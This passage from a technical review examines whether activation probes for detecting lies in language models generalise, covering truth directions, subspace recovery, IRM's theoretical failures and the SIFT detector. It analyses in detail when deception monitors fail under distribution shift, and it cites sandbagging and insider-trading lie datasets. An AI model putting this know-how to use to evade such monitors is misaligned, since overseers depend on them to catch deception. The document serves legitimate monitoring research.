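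The proof isn't specific to truth, and the same pattern appeared for probes that classify gender or perform general language tasks. The measure is less useful for forecasting than the R² suggests, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled target data, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. The measure's main use is to show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

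### Are truth directions orthogonal?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven tasks, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between the general knowledge tasks but did much worse on most other pairs of tasks. The ordinary cosine between two probes was mostly below 0.5, and its correlation with transfer was 0.59. When a penalty forced the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates.

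"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for a cosine of 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activations of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The lack of overlap between sparse probes is also weak evidence. When several coordinates contain the same information, a sparsity penalty tends to keep one of them rather arbitrarily, so two probes can use different coordinates and still give similar scores.

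Their evidence from combining tasks is harder to dismiss. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. No weighted sum of the six separate probes closed the gap, and neither did a larger network with 16 expert probes. Yet a probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the task-specific ones.

In both studies, then, joint training works on the datasets it includes. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single dataset fails to find it, but joint training can succeed without any shared feature. Suppose feature J separates lies from honest answers in one dataset and is constant in another, while feature K does the reverse. The sum J + K works on both datasets, although neither feature does alone. On a third dataset where only a different feature tracks lying, J + K would be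 no better than guessing.

Azizian and colleagues found that adding together the weights of seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. This is what we would expect if the joint probe were mostly a bundle of separate detectors. Ying and colleagues raise the same possibility for their own general directions. The way to tell a bundle from a shared feature is to leave a whole dataset out of training and then test on it.

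The labels differ between the studies too. Azizian and colleagues label any wrong answer as incorrect, even if the model's activations represent it as true. Feature A is low for such answers, so their results don't show that a direction for lying would fail to transfer. They do show that a cautious threshold helps little when transfer fails. With one task left out and a calibration method designed for multiple tasks, the probe approved 9% of wrong answers on average, well under the target of 30%, but it approved only 24% of correct answers.

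### Removing directions in stages

To find out which directions are shared, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and deleted the direction it used. They call the procedure Stratified INLP, after an older method named iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together, and let v be its direction, scaled to length 1.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (x·v)v, which removes everything along v.
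3. Train a new probe on the reduced activations and repeat. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones.
4. Do the same for smaller groups of datasets, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
5. Do the same for each dataset alone, using whatever is left.

The first step found a direction whose accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. Four additional perpendicular directions also worked well across the datasets. With the shared directions removed, probes could still classify their own dataset accurately, but they were close to chance on most others.

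Ying and colleagues interpret the leftover directions as truth directions for a single domain. These directions could equally be artefacts, such as a pattern in how Gemini turns true statements about fiction into false ones. Either way, a probe can do well on a dataset without using anything that other datasets share.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions between these extremes. They used LEACE, which changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a chosen label. They erased the difference between true and false for one truth type, retrained probes on each of the other datasets, and tested each probe on every dataset.

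The retrained probes remained perfect on their own datasets and fell to chance on the erased type. They still transferred to some of the remaining types but failed completely on others. The types must therefore share directions in overlapping groups, because erasing a single direction common to all types would have erased it for every type, and the probes wouldn't have transferred at all if each type had only its own direction.

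To estimate the size of these groups, Ying and colleagues fitted a model that assigns a capacity to every possible group of datasets, with a penalty on total capacity. The largest capacities went to groups of three to six datasets. This is weaker evidence than the erasure experiment because the penalty favours sharing: one unit of shared capacity can explain several transfer results but counts only once towards the total. Neither analysis shows that the language model uses these directions when it writes an answer. Ying and colleagues tested that separately by steering the language model along them.

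For a monitor, the overlap means a direction shared by four datasets may be absent from a fifth. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible, without assuming the data cover every kind of deception.

### Recovering a subspace from averages and variances

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) starts from the directions that change between environments and discards them. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, assume that each activation x is a linear mixture of stable features u and spurious features r:

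x = Mu + Nr

M and N are fixed matrices. The label y is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. The mean of u is yμ in every environment, while the mean of r is yμ_e, which depends on the environment e. The average activation of the lies in environment e is then Mμ + Nμ_e. The first term is the same everywhere, so any difference between two environments' averages for lies must come from spurious features.

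The version called ISR-Mean uses this in four steps:

1. Average the activations of the lies in each environment.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these averages, which finds the directions along which they differ most.
3. Keep only the directions along which they don't differ.
4. Project all the activations onto the directions that remain and train an ordinary probe there.

ISR-Mean solves the problem of the sum and the difference. In the earlier example with three environments, let each feature be +1 when it fires and −1 when it doesn't. Among lies, A averages 0.6 in every environment, while B averages 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. If the activation contains only A + B and A − B, the three averages are (1.4, −0.2), (1.2, 0) and (−0.2, 1.4). These points lie on a straight line, and the direction perpendicular to it corresponds to the sum of the two coordinates, which is 2A. ISR-Mean therefore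 recovers A even though no one listed it as a feature.

With E environments, there are E averages, and they can differ along at most E − 1 directions. Exposing d spurious dimensions therefore takes d + 1 environments. ISR-Cov, the other version, compares how the activations vary within a class. If the spurious features have variance σ_e² in environment e, subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from another's leaves

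(σ₁² − σ₂²)NNᵀ

This difference exposes all the spurious dimensions at once, so two environments are enough. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to several classes and to numerical outcomes.

| Version | Environments needed for d spurious dimensions | What must differ between them |
|---|---|---|
| ISR-Mean | d + 1 | Averages within one class |
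| ISR-Cov | 2 | Variances within one class |
| ISR-Multiclass, with k classes | d/k, rounded up, + 1 | Averages within every class |
| ISR-Regression | d + 1 | The relation between spurious and stable features |

The multiclass version can also help with two classes, because the averages of honest answers provide information too. For 20 spurious dimensions, it would need 11 environments instead of 21, provided the two classes' averages don't mirror each other.

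ISR-Cov needs only two environments, but it depends on the variances differing between them. Among lies, B's variance is 0.36 in the first and third environments and 0.64 in the second. Comparing the first and third would therefore reveal nothing about B, even though its relation to lying reverses between them. Wang and colleagues suggest combining several pairs of environments, mainly to reduce sampling noise, and this would also help here.

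Both versions suit activations from a frozen language model because they need only averages or covariances, a standard matrix decomposition and a linear probe. Their training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. Wang and colleagues applied them to hidden-layer features from trained networks, replacing only the final classifier. The table gives the lowest accuracy across combinations of label and environment.

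| Task and source of the features | Original classifier | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds, ResNet-50 | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Blond or dark hair, ResNet-50 | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, BERT | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Waterbirds or landbirds, pretrained CLIP | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |

The last row is closest to an activation monitor, because CLIP is a general-purpose image model and only a linear classifier was fitted to its features. ISR-Mean helped a lot in that row and ISR-Cov hardly helped, so ISR-Cov isn't always the better version, even though it needs fewer environments. On the birds with ResNet features, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when only a tenth of the examples had environment labels.

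Language model activations would be a much harder case. With 4,096 dimensions and three environments, the averages of the lies can expose at most two spurious directions. The other 4,094 pass whether or not they are stable. The averages also differ slightly by chance in a finite sample, so an exposed direction may be mostly noise. The developer must decide how many directions to keep.

ISR-Mean can also discard a good feature. It would remove the earlier unit whose level shifts between environments, because the unit's average among lies shifts too. A developer could avoid this by applying the same steps to the gap between the two classes' averages, which stays the same for that unit.

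### Letting a language model choose the components

Many developers have only one training dataset, so they can't make comparisons like these. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (ICML workshop, 2026), Yoo and Skapars tested whether a language model could pick the transferable directions instead. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing lies and tested them on sandbagging and two insider trading datasets, one in which a trader reports on a trade and one in which the trader is asked to confirm that no inside information was used.

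They first reduced the role-playing activations to their 100 largest principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Probes trained on the target datasets within these components had AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so the components contained the necessary information. They then added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the target, while still fitting the probe's weights to role-playing data. For trading reports and sandbagging, 8 to 15 components nearly matched the target-trained probes. This search used labels from the target, so it shows what a good choice of components could achieve, but a developer without those labels couldn't use it.

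Two obvious shortcuts failed to find such a set. Choosing the components with the most variance was much worse on the two harder targets. Choosing those with the largest weights in the original role-playing probe was no better than using the full activations, so the directions that probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred.

For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave the language model, GPT-5-mini, the 8 highest-scoring and 8 lowest-scoring role-playing examples. It described the contrast between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings for habits of wording and task-specific phrases. No component was rated above 6, so they kept the 19 that were rated 6 in each of two runs.

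| Target dataset | All activations | 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | Search using target labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The probe already had an AUROC of 0.874 on the trading confirmations, which left little room for improvement. A probe trained on the 81 rejected components did worse on all three targets than one trained on the 19 kept components, so the gain doesn't come merely from using fewer dimensions.

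The proof by Lin and colleagues that pooled data can't identify the invariant features still applies, but here GPT-5-mini's general knowledge of how people deceive provides extra information. It gave a 6 to one component that contrasted denials with specific details, which could plausibly matter in many settings. But it gave only a 3 to a component that contrasted medical leave with project updates, even though the search with target labels had chosen this component for both trading reports and sandbagging, so a component can transfer well without sounding general. The result comes from a single model and a single source dataset, and the gain on sandbagging, the least similar target, was small.

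### When there may be no stable direction

All these methods assume that some direction keeps working when the data changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal representations still separate true statements from false ones after superficial changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, put words in the order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them.

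Most transfer studies test a fixed probe on new data. Haller and colleagues instead trained and tested their probes on the rewritten statements, so a low score couldn't be the result of learning the direction from different data. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models and four collections of questions or statements.

Separability fell as the text became more surprising to the model, for both linear and nonlinear probes. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and declined steadily. The decline was steepest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and shallowest in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so larger models weren't necessarily more robust. Translation lowered AUROC without making the text measurably more surprising, so a monitor that checked for unusual text wouldn't have detected the problem.

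The typos and odd punctuation are artificial and may remove information as well as change its appearance. The experiment also used statements supplied to the models, not lies the models wrote. Still, it shows that a feature's relation to truth can weaken gradually without reversing, and that better training data for the probe won't always restore it.

Negation was an exception. Retrained nonlinear probes separated negated statements just as well as the originals, although earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this failure depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 between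 layers 4 and 10. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. One follows truth in ordinary sentences but reverses in negated ones, while the other, more general direction follows truth in both. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and the general direction dominated in later layers. A developer who examined only layer 7 might wrongly conclude that no stable direction existed.

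Retraining a probe on labelled examples from the new environment is a useful check. If the retrained probe works, the information is still present and a shared direction may exist. If it fails at every layer, choosing different directions won't help a linear monitor, and the developer should treat that environment as outside the monitor's coverage.

### Stable under paraphrase, or stable in relation to the label

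Researchers also use "invariant" for features that keep the same value when someone rewords a text. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for such features by comparing two kinds of edits. For the question "What is the official language of France?", they collected paraphrases and also questions with a different meaning, such as one about the national currency. They then solved

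S_changed v = λ S_paraphrase v

where each S is a matrix that records how the activation moves under one kind of edit. A direction v with a large λ moves a lot when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does.

These directions were tested by replacing one text's activation along them with another text's and measuring the effect on the model's next-word probabilities. The effect was small when the other text was a paraphrase, with a divergence of 0.03 to 0.05 across nine models. The divergence was 0.34 to 0.43 when the other text had a different meaning but came from the same group of questions, and nearly 1 when it came from an unrelated group. The method finds a separate set of directions for each group of questions, so it doesn't provide a single projection that a monitor could apply to every conversation.

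Even a universal version wouldn't rule out feature B, since B survives paraphrasing. No label appears in the equation, and nothing in it favours features related to lying. The two kinds of invariance can come apart in either direction:

| Feature | Same value after a paraphrase? | Same relation to lying under every instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| A: contradicts what the model holds true | yes | yes |
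| B: disobeys an instruction | yes | no |
| A phrase common in one dataset's lies | no | no |
| A mixture of A and formal tone, where tone is unrelated to lying | no | yes |

If we required identical values after every paraphrase, we would reject the mixture in the last row, which is noisier than A but would still work in a monitor.

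## Invariant risk minimization and why it fails

The methods so far choose features or directions first and then train a probe on them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does both at once by adding a condition about environments to the training. It needs no list of variables, so in principle it could recover A from activations that contain only A + B and A − B. Arjovsky and colleagues also designed it to tolerate a label that is noisier in some environments than in others, which ICP's standard test does not. Most of what we know about IRM comes from theory and image classifiers, so conclusions about monitors are mostly extrapolated from those.

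### The objective

IRM splits a classifier into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into a new set of numbers, and a classifier w turns those numbers into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

The sum is ordinary training error, and the condition is the new part. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) stresses that w has to minimize the loss in each environment separately, not the total. For the usual losses, the best classifier predicts the average label at each value of the representation, so one classifier can be best in every environment only if each value has the same average label in every environment where it occurs.

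In an image classifier, Φ is most of the network. In a monitor for a frozen language model, the input is the model's activation, and Φ is whatever the developer trains on top of it. If Φ and w are both linear, they combine into a single weight vector, which is an ordinary probe. IRM can then change which direction the probe uses, but not what the language model computes.

The first two environments of the earlier worked example illustrate the condition. A was correct on 80% of answers in both, while B was correct on 90% in the first and 80% in the second. Let each feature be +1 when it fires and −1 when it doesn't, and label lies +1 and honest answers −1. The multiple of A that best predicts the label is 0.6 in both environments. For B it is 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second, so no single multiple of B is best in both.

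### The practical versions

The exact problem contains a separate optimization for every environment, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls it generally infeasible. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a version called IRMv1:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the score, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The slope shows how the loss in environment e would change if all the scores there were scaled up slightly. A slope of zero means that the scores are the right size. λ sets the weight of this term relative to ordinary error. EIIL, the method for inferring environments, splits the data to make the same slope steep, whereas IRMv1 trains the classifier to make it flat.

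With logistic loss, the slope is the average of

(predicted probability of a lie − label) × score

where the label is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer. The slope is positive where the probe is overconfident and negative where it is underconfident.

Fixing w prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking Φ and enlarging w to match, which would leave every prediction unchanged. For linear predictors, fixing w loses nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a weight vector can be split into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment exactly when all the slopes are zero. A more obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, works badly because it is discontinuous at the correct solution and approaches zero as the representation gives more and more weight to the spurious feature.

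Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler alternative, V-REx, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. It penalizes differences in loss between environments:

minimize Σ_e R_e + λ · Var(R_1, …, R_E)

IRMv1 asks for scores of the right size everywhere, while V-REx asks for equally good predictions everywhere. For the two environments above, with half the squared error as the loss, the terms are:

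| Probe | Loss, environment 1 | Loss, environment 2 | Sum of squared slopes | Variance of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × A | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 × B | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 |

Ordinary training selects B, whose total loss is 0.51, compared with 0.64 for A. The first two environments differ so little that the penalty on this B probe is small, and IRMv1 ranks A above it only if λ is greater than about 13. In the third environment, where B is right on only 10% of answers, the same probe's squared slope is 1.10, more than a hundred times the total for the first two environments.

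### One success and one failure

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured-digits task to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1. X₁ stands for the digit's shape and disagrees with Y in a fixed share α of cases. X₂ stands for its colour and disagrees with Y in a share β that depends on the environment. For a lie monitor, X₁ would be A and X₂ would be B. The calculations assume unlimited data, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results.

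In the first case, α is 0.25 and β is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data, follows the colour whenever the two bits disagree. Exact IRM and the linear form that IRMv1 approximates both ignore colour and predict 0.5 × X₁. In a test environment where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, ERM is also wrong 90% of the time, with a loss of 0.985. IRM's loss is 0.375, the same as in training. Always predicting 0 would give a loss of 0.5.

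In the second case, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2 and 0.25, so the stable feature is also the more accurate one, which ought to make this case easier.

| | ERM | Exact IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on X₁ | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Weight on X₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Loss, training environment with β = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss, training environment with β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
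| Loss, test environment with β = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on the spurious feature more than ordinary training does, and it does worse in the test environment. As λ increases, IRMv1's results move smoothly from the first column to the last, so a stronger penalty makes the problem worse.

The three predictors always agree on the sign of the answer, but the difference between them matters for a monitor with a strict threshold. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when linear IRM's score exceeds 0.5, which happens only when both features indicate a lie. In the first training environment, this monitor would catch 72% of lies with a false positive rate of 2%. In the test environment, it would catch 9% of lies with a false positive rate of 9%, which is no better than chance. An ERM monitor with the same threshold would raise the same alarms. A monitor using X₁ alone would catch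 90% of lies with a false positive rate of 10% in every environment.

Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on real coloured digits. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in the first case and only matched it in the second, so the failure was milder than the theory predicts. But the first result depends on how the settings are chosen. Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test environment to help pick IRMv1's settings. When Kamath and colleagues instead picked the network that best met the training objective, IRMv1 did worse than always predicting 0, even in the first case. A developer with no labelled data from the shifted environment can't use it to pick settings either, and there is no established way to choose λ.

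### Why the linear form accepts the bad solution

Exact IRM requires each score to correspond to the same average label in every environment. The linear form checks only whether scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in each environment, so errors at different scores can cancel out. The next table compares linear IRM's predictions in the second case with the true average labels.

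| Features | Predicted | True average, β = 0.2 | True average, β = 0.25 | True average, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ both +1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| X₁ = +1, X₂ = −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The predictor is overconfident when the features agree and underconfident when they disagree. The slope weights each error by how often the case occurs and by the size of the score, and with these weights the two errors cancel exactly in all three environments. In the third environment, both labels are equally likely when the features agree, yet the prediction is 0.96 and the penalty is zero.

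Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out when this happens. Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, and let the score be w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. The slope is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂

The environment enters only through b. If w₁ = 1/(2a), the two terms containing b are equal and drop out, so the equation no longer depends on the environment. What remains is

w₂² = ½ − 1/(4a²)

This has a nonzero solution when a² > ½, which means α is below 0.146 or above 0.854. Adding more environments of the same kind can't remove this solution, because it satisfies the invariance condition in all of them. When β is below about 0.28 in every training environment, it also has a lower training loss than the correct solution, so linear IRM selects it.

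The failure therefore occurs when the stable feature is highly accurate. It affects an A that is right 90% of the time, but not one that is right 80% of the time. Probes usually use logistic loss, for which Kamath and colleagues found the same failure when α is below 0.077.

Arjovsky and colleagues warned that a linear check could give a zero penalty to a predictor that isn't invariant, and they left open whether minimizing the full objective could still select such a predictor. The two-bit example shows that it can. A richer class of classifiers w would detect errors at particular scores, but training with one is harder. A developer can still check for these errors after training by sorting the scores into bins and comparing the share of lies in each bin across environments, using data with the same overall rate of lying.

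With a large enough penalty, V-REx avoids this particular failure of IRMv1 and finds the right answer. The bad solution has slightly different losses in the two training environments, 0.151 and 0.167, which V-REx penalizes. For a linear score, the losses are equal only if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/a, and the best predictor that meets this condition is the right one, 0.8 × X₁.

However, requiring equal losses is sometimes a mistake. Kamath and colleagues give another example in which two features are each stable but no combination of them is. X₁ is 0 in a third of cases in every environment, while the share of cases where X₂ is 0 ranges from nearly none to nearly all. The best prediction from X₁ alone is 0.3 × X₁, and the best from X₂ alone is 0.3 × X₂. If X₂ is seldom 0 in training, exact IRM chooses it, and it is then useless in environments where it is almost always 0. Similarly, a unit that detects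 invented facts would be useless where nearly all lies are denials. V-REx would choose X₁. But if X₂ were the only stable feature, V-REx would penalize it for being less informative in some environments, although each of its values means the same in all of them.

### How many environments a probe would need

With only two features, two environments were enough to identify the exact invariant predictors. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied the case of many features. Their model resembles the one behind ISR. The classifier receives a mixture of stable features and d spurious features whose averages for each label vary between environments.

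When the mixture is linear and the environments are in general position, exact IRM finds the best stable predictor if and only if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training loss, so IRM selects it. This happens even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

Spurious features can pass the invariance test together. Suppose, for example, that B and T, a measure of formal tone, each have a variance of 1, and that each feature's average for honest answers is the negative of its average for lies.

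| Average among lies | B | T | B + T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Environment 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later environment | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Neither B nor T is stable, but B + T has exactly the same relation to lying in the first two environments. If A averages 2 among lies, also with a variance of 1, a monitor using only A is wrong 2.3% of the time, and one using only B + T is wrong 1.7% of the time. A purely spurious predictor therefore satisfies the condition and looks better than the correct one, but it is wrong 98% of the time in the later environment.

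In general, each environment places one condition on the mixture, and d spurious features provide d adjustable weights, so the weights can meet every condition when there are no more environments than spurious features. For the stable-looking mixture to be selected alone, it must be a stronger signal than the stable features, as it is here. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this to be more likely when there are few environments relative to spurious dimensions.

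For a linear probe, 30 spurious dimensions would therefore require 31 suitable environments. Nobody knows how many spurious dimensions there really are. In the truth study by Ying and colleagues, even activations with fewer than 100 effective dimensions could contain dozens of spurious ones. Most studies of deception use a handful of datasets, and some of those are near duplicates when treated as environments.

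Arjovsky and colleagues had their own guarantee for linear problems. For inputs with D dimensions and a representation of rank r, it requires more than

D − r + D/r

environments. A ten-dimensional representation of activations with 4,096 dimensions would need about 4,500. They call this result pessimistic and point out that two environments were often enough in their experiments. In one set of simulations with ten stable and ten spurious features, IRM recovered the right weights more accurately than ERM or ICP from three environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that the guarantee depends on the rank of the representation, which nothing in the IRM objective controls.

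Developers who build their own environments need only two, rather than dozens, if the second reverses every spurious feature and keeps the variances the same. The proof of failure assumes that the spurious averages in different environments are linearly independent, meaning that no environment's averages are a combination of the others'. Reversing the features breaks that assumption. For example, B and T might average 2 and 1 among lies in the first environment and −2 and −1 in the second. A mixture of B and T then has the same relation to lying in both environments only if it has no relation to lying in either.

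This is a good argument for designs such as forced-opposite questions, which make obedience conflict with truth. But one overlooked feature can make such a design fail. If B goes from 2 to −2 while T goes from 1 to 1.5, the mixture 0.125B + T averages 1.25 in both environments and looks stable again.

Extrapolating from the environments tested also requires an assumption about the untested ones. Kamath and colleagues proved that almost any two environments are enough to identify all the exact invariant predictors if the set of possible inputs is finite and the data depend on some underlying setting through analytic functions. An analytic function's behaviour in one region determines its behaviour everywhere. Continuity alone isn't enough. In their counterexample, X₁ is wrong in 10% of cases throughout the first quarter of the setting's range, and then its error rate starts to change. Even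 infinitely many environments from the first quarter wouldn't reveal that change.

### Nonlinear detectors

Rosenfeld and colleagues also considered classifiers that can compute any function. They constructed one that behaves like the best stable predictor close to the training environments and like ordinary ERM everywhere else. Almost no training examples fall where it behaves like ERM, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. With 300 spurious dimensions, the share of such examples can be below one in 10¹⁶, too few to appear in any real dataset.

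If the averages in a new environment are far enough from all those seen in training, the classifier acts like ERM on nearly every example. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no real improvement over ERM in this setting, since ERM already does reasonably well on environments close to the training ones. They extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of the losses.

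The theorem shows that such a classifier exists and satisfies the objective almost perfectly, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the classifier memorize them. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) argues that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap considerably. It also gives the main theoretical defence of IRM. When the inputs include effects of the label or share hidden causes with it, ERM stays biased no matter how much data it has, while IRM can come close to the right predictor.

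A linear probe can't behave one way near the training data and another way elsewhere, so this construction doesn't apply to it. It does apply to detectors that use a neural network on top of the activations, and to fine-tuning the language model itself with an IRM penalty. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes a causal method for the nonlinear case. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) replaces the penalty with a game in which each environment trains its own classifier and the final predictor averages them. The game changes how the predictor is trained, but it doesn't supply the information that is missing when there are too few environments.

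### Small samples and perfect fits

All the failures above occur even with unlimited data. In real samples, even a stable feature has slightly different error rates in different environments, so a condition that requires exact invariance rejects it. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments, where X₁ is always wrong 25% of the time and X₂ is wrong 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the environment. Linear IRM finds the correct predictor with these exact rates. When they changed each rate by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, linear IRM returned the predictor that always outputs 0.

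Estimating a 25% error rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 7,500 examples per environment. With 500, the standard error is nearly two percentage points. IRMv1 tolerates sampling error better because its penalty is finite. With the altered rates, it behaved almost normally at small λ but collapsed abruptly to 0 as λ grew. So λ must be large enough to discourage use of the spurious feature but small enough to tolerate sampling noise, and the suitable range depends on the amount of data.

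The obvious repair is to accept small violations. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* analyses a version of the linear form that allows them and bounds the number of examples it needs. Kamath and colleagues describe a similar tolerance for exact IRM, but say it is still an open question how to implement it.

Training a probe on activations adds another problem, because a linear probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly. Both penalties are then close to zero whichever features the probe uses. If every training example has a score of 10 toward its correct label, the slope in each environment is about −0.0005 and its square is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The losses are also close to zero in every environment, so they barely differ and the V-REx penalty is tiny.

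Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result in *Malign Overfitting*. In a simple linear model with many more dimensions than examples, no rule that fits all the training data with even a small margin produces an invariant classifier. A better penalty therefore can't fix the problem unless it also stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly. The result is also relevant to worst-group training, another way to use the same environments.

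The proposed fix is to split the data in two, train a separate classifier for each environment on the first part, and use the second part to choose how to combine them, subject to the invariance condition. The second step chooses only a few weights, so the classifier can't memorize the second part. In the same model, this method provably finds an invariant classifier. For a monitor, a similar precaution would be to reduce the activations to a small number of directions before applying an invariance penalty, and to measure the penalty on examples that weren't used to train the probe.

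### From image benchmarks to hidden states

The best-known empirical criticism of IRM is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several environments, with common rules for choosing settings. No method they tested, including IRM, beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average. Much of the apparent progress in earlier papers had come from weak ERM baselines and inconsistent tuning.

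Defenders can reasonably argue that these datasets mostly test the wrong kind of change. A photograph and a sketch of a dog differ in style, but style may not predict the label in either set. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this distinction in *OoD-Bench* by separating datasets that introduce new styles from datasets that change the correlation between a cue and the label. Methods that beat ERM on one kind of shift generally didn't beat it on the other. Feature B's correlation with the label changes, so DomainBed's average is weak evidence about a lie monitor. DomainBed's lesson about tuning applies more directly, because a monitor's developers also have to choose λ without seeing the environments that matter.

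Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is closer to monitoring. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on this task in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, moving in stages from artificial data with an artificial cue to natural data with natural cues. IRM had only a small advantage over ERM in the realistic tests. Its results also varied with the random seed, dataset size, and how common and how strong the misleading cue was. The classifiers were full language models trained for the task, so they could learn new features. A probe on a frozen model can only use features the model already has, though these may include the ones it needs.

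The closest test so far is *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), a detector meant to detect whether a model's written reasoning actually produced its answer. SIFT reads hidden states across layers and reasoning steps, reduces them to measures such as how quickly they change, and passes these to a small neural network. Its training combines an IRM penalty with an adversarial penalty that discourages the network from representing the environment. The environments are changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or translating the text. The data consist of 14,996 reasoning traces derived from 750 problems.

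SIFT's classification flipped after 10% of these harmless changes, compared with 25% for an ordinary hidden-state probe. Removing the IRM penalty raised SIFT's rate to 21%, a larger increase than removing any other component caused. When SIFT was trained on four language models at once, removing the penalty lowered its AUROC on other models from 0.65 to 0.61. These results are some of the most direct evidence that IRM can help a hidden-state classifier.

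The gain in accuracy on new data was much smaller:

| Detector | AUROC, familiar data | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

SIFT's performance drops less when conditions change, partly because it starts lower. On a new subject or model, it is hardly better than the probe. It also gave no verdict on 51% of traces. Those were longer and more often came from a changed language or model, so the traces it did judge were easier.

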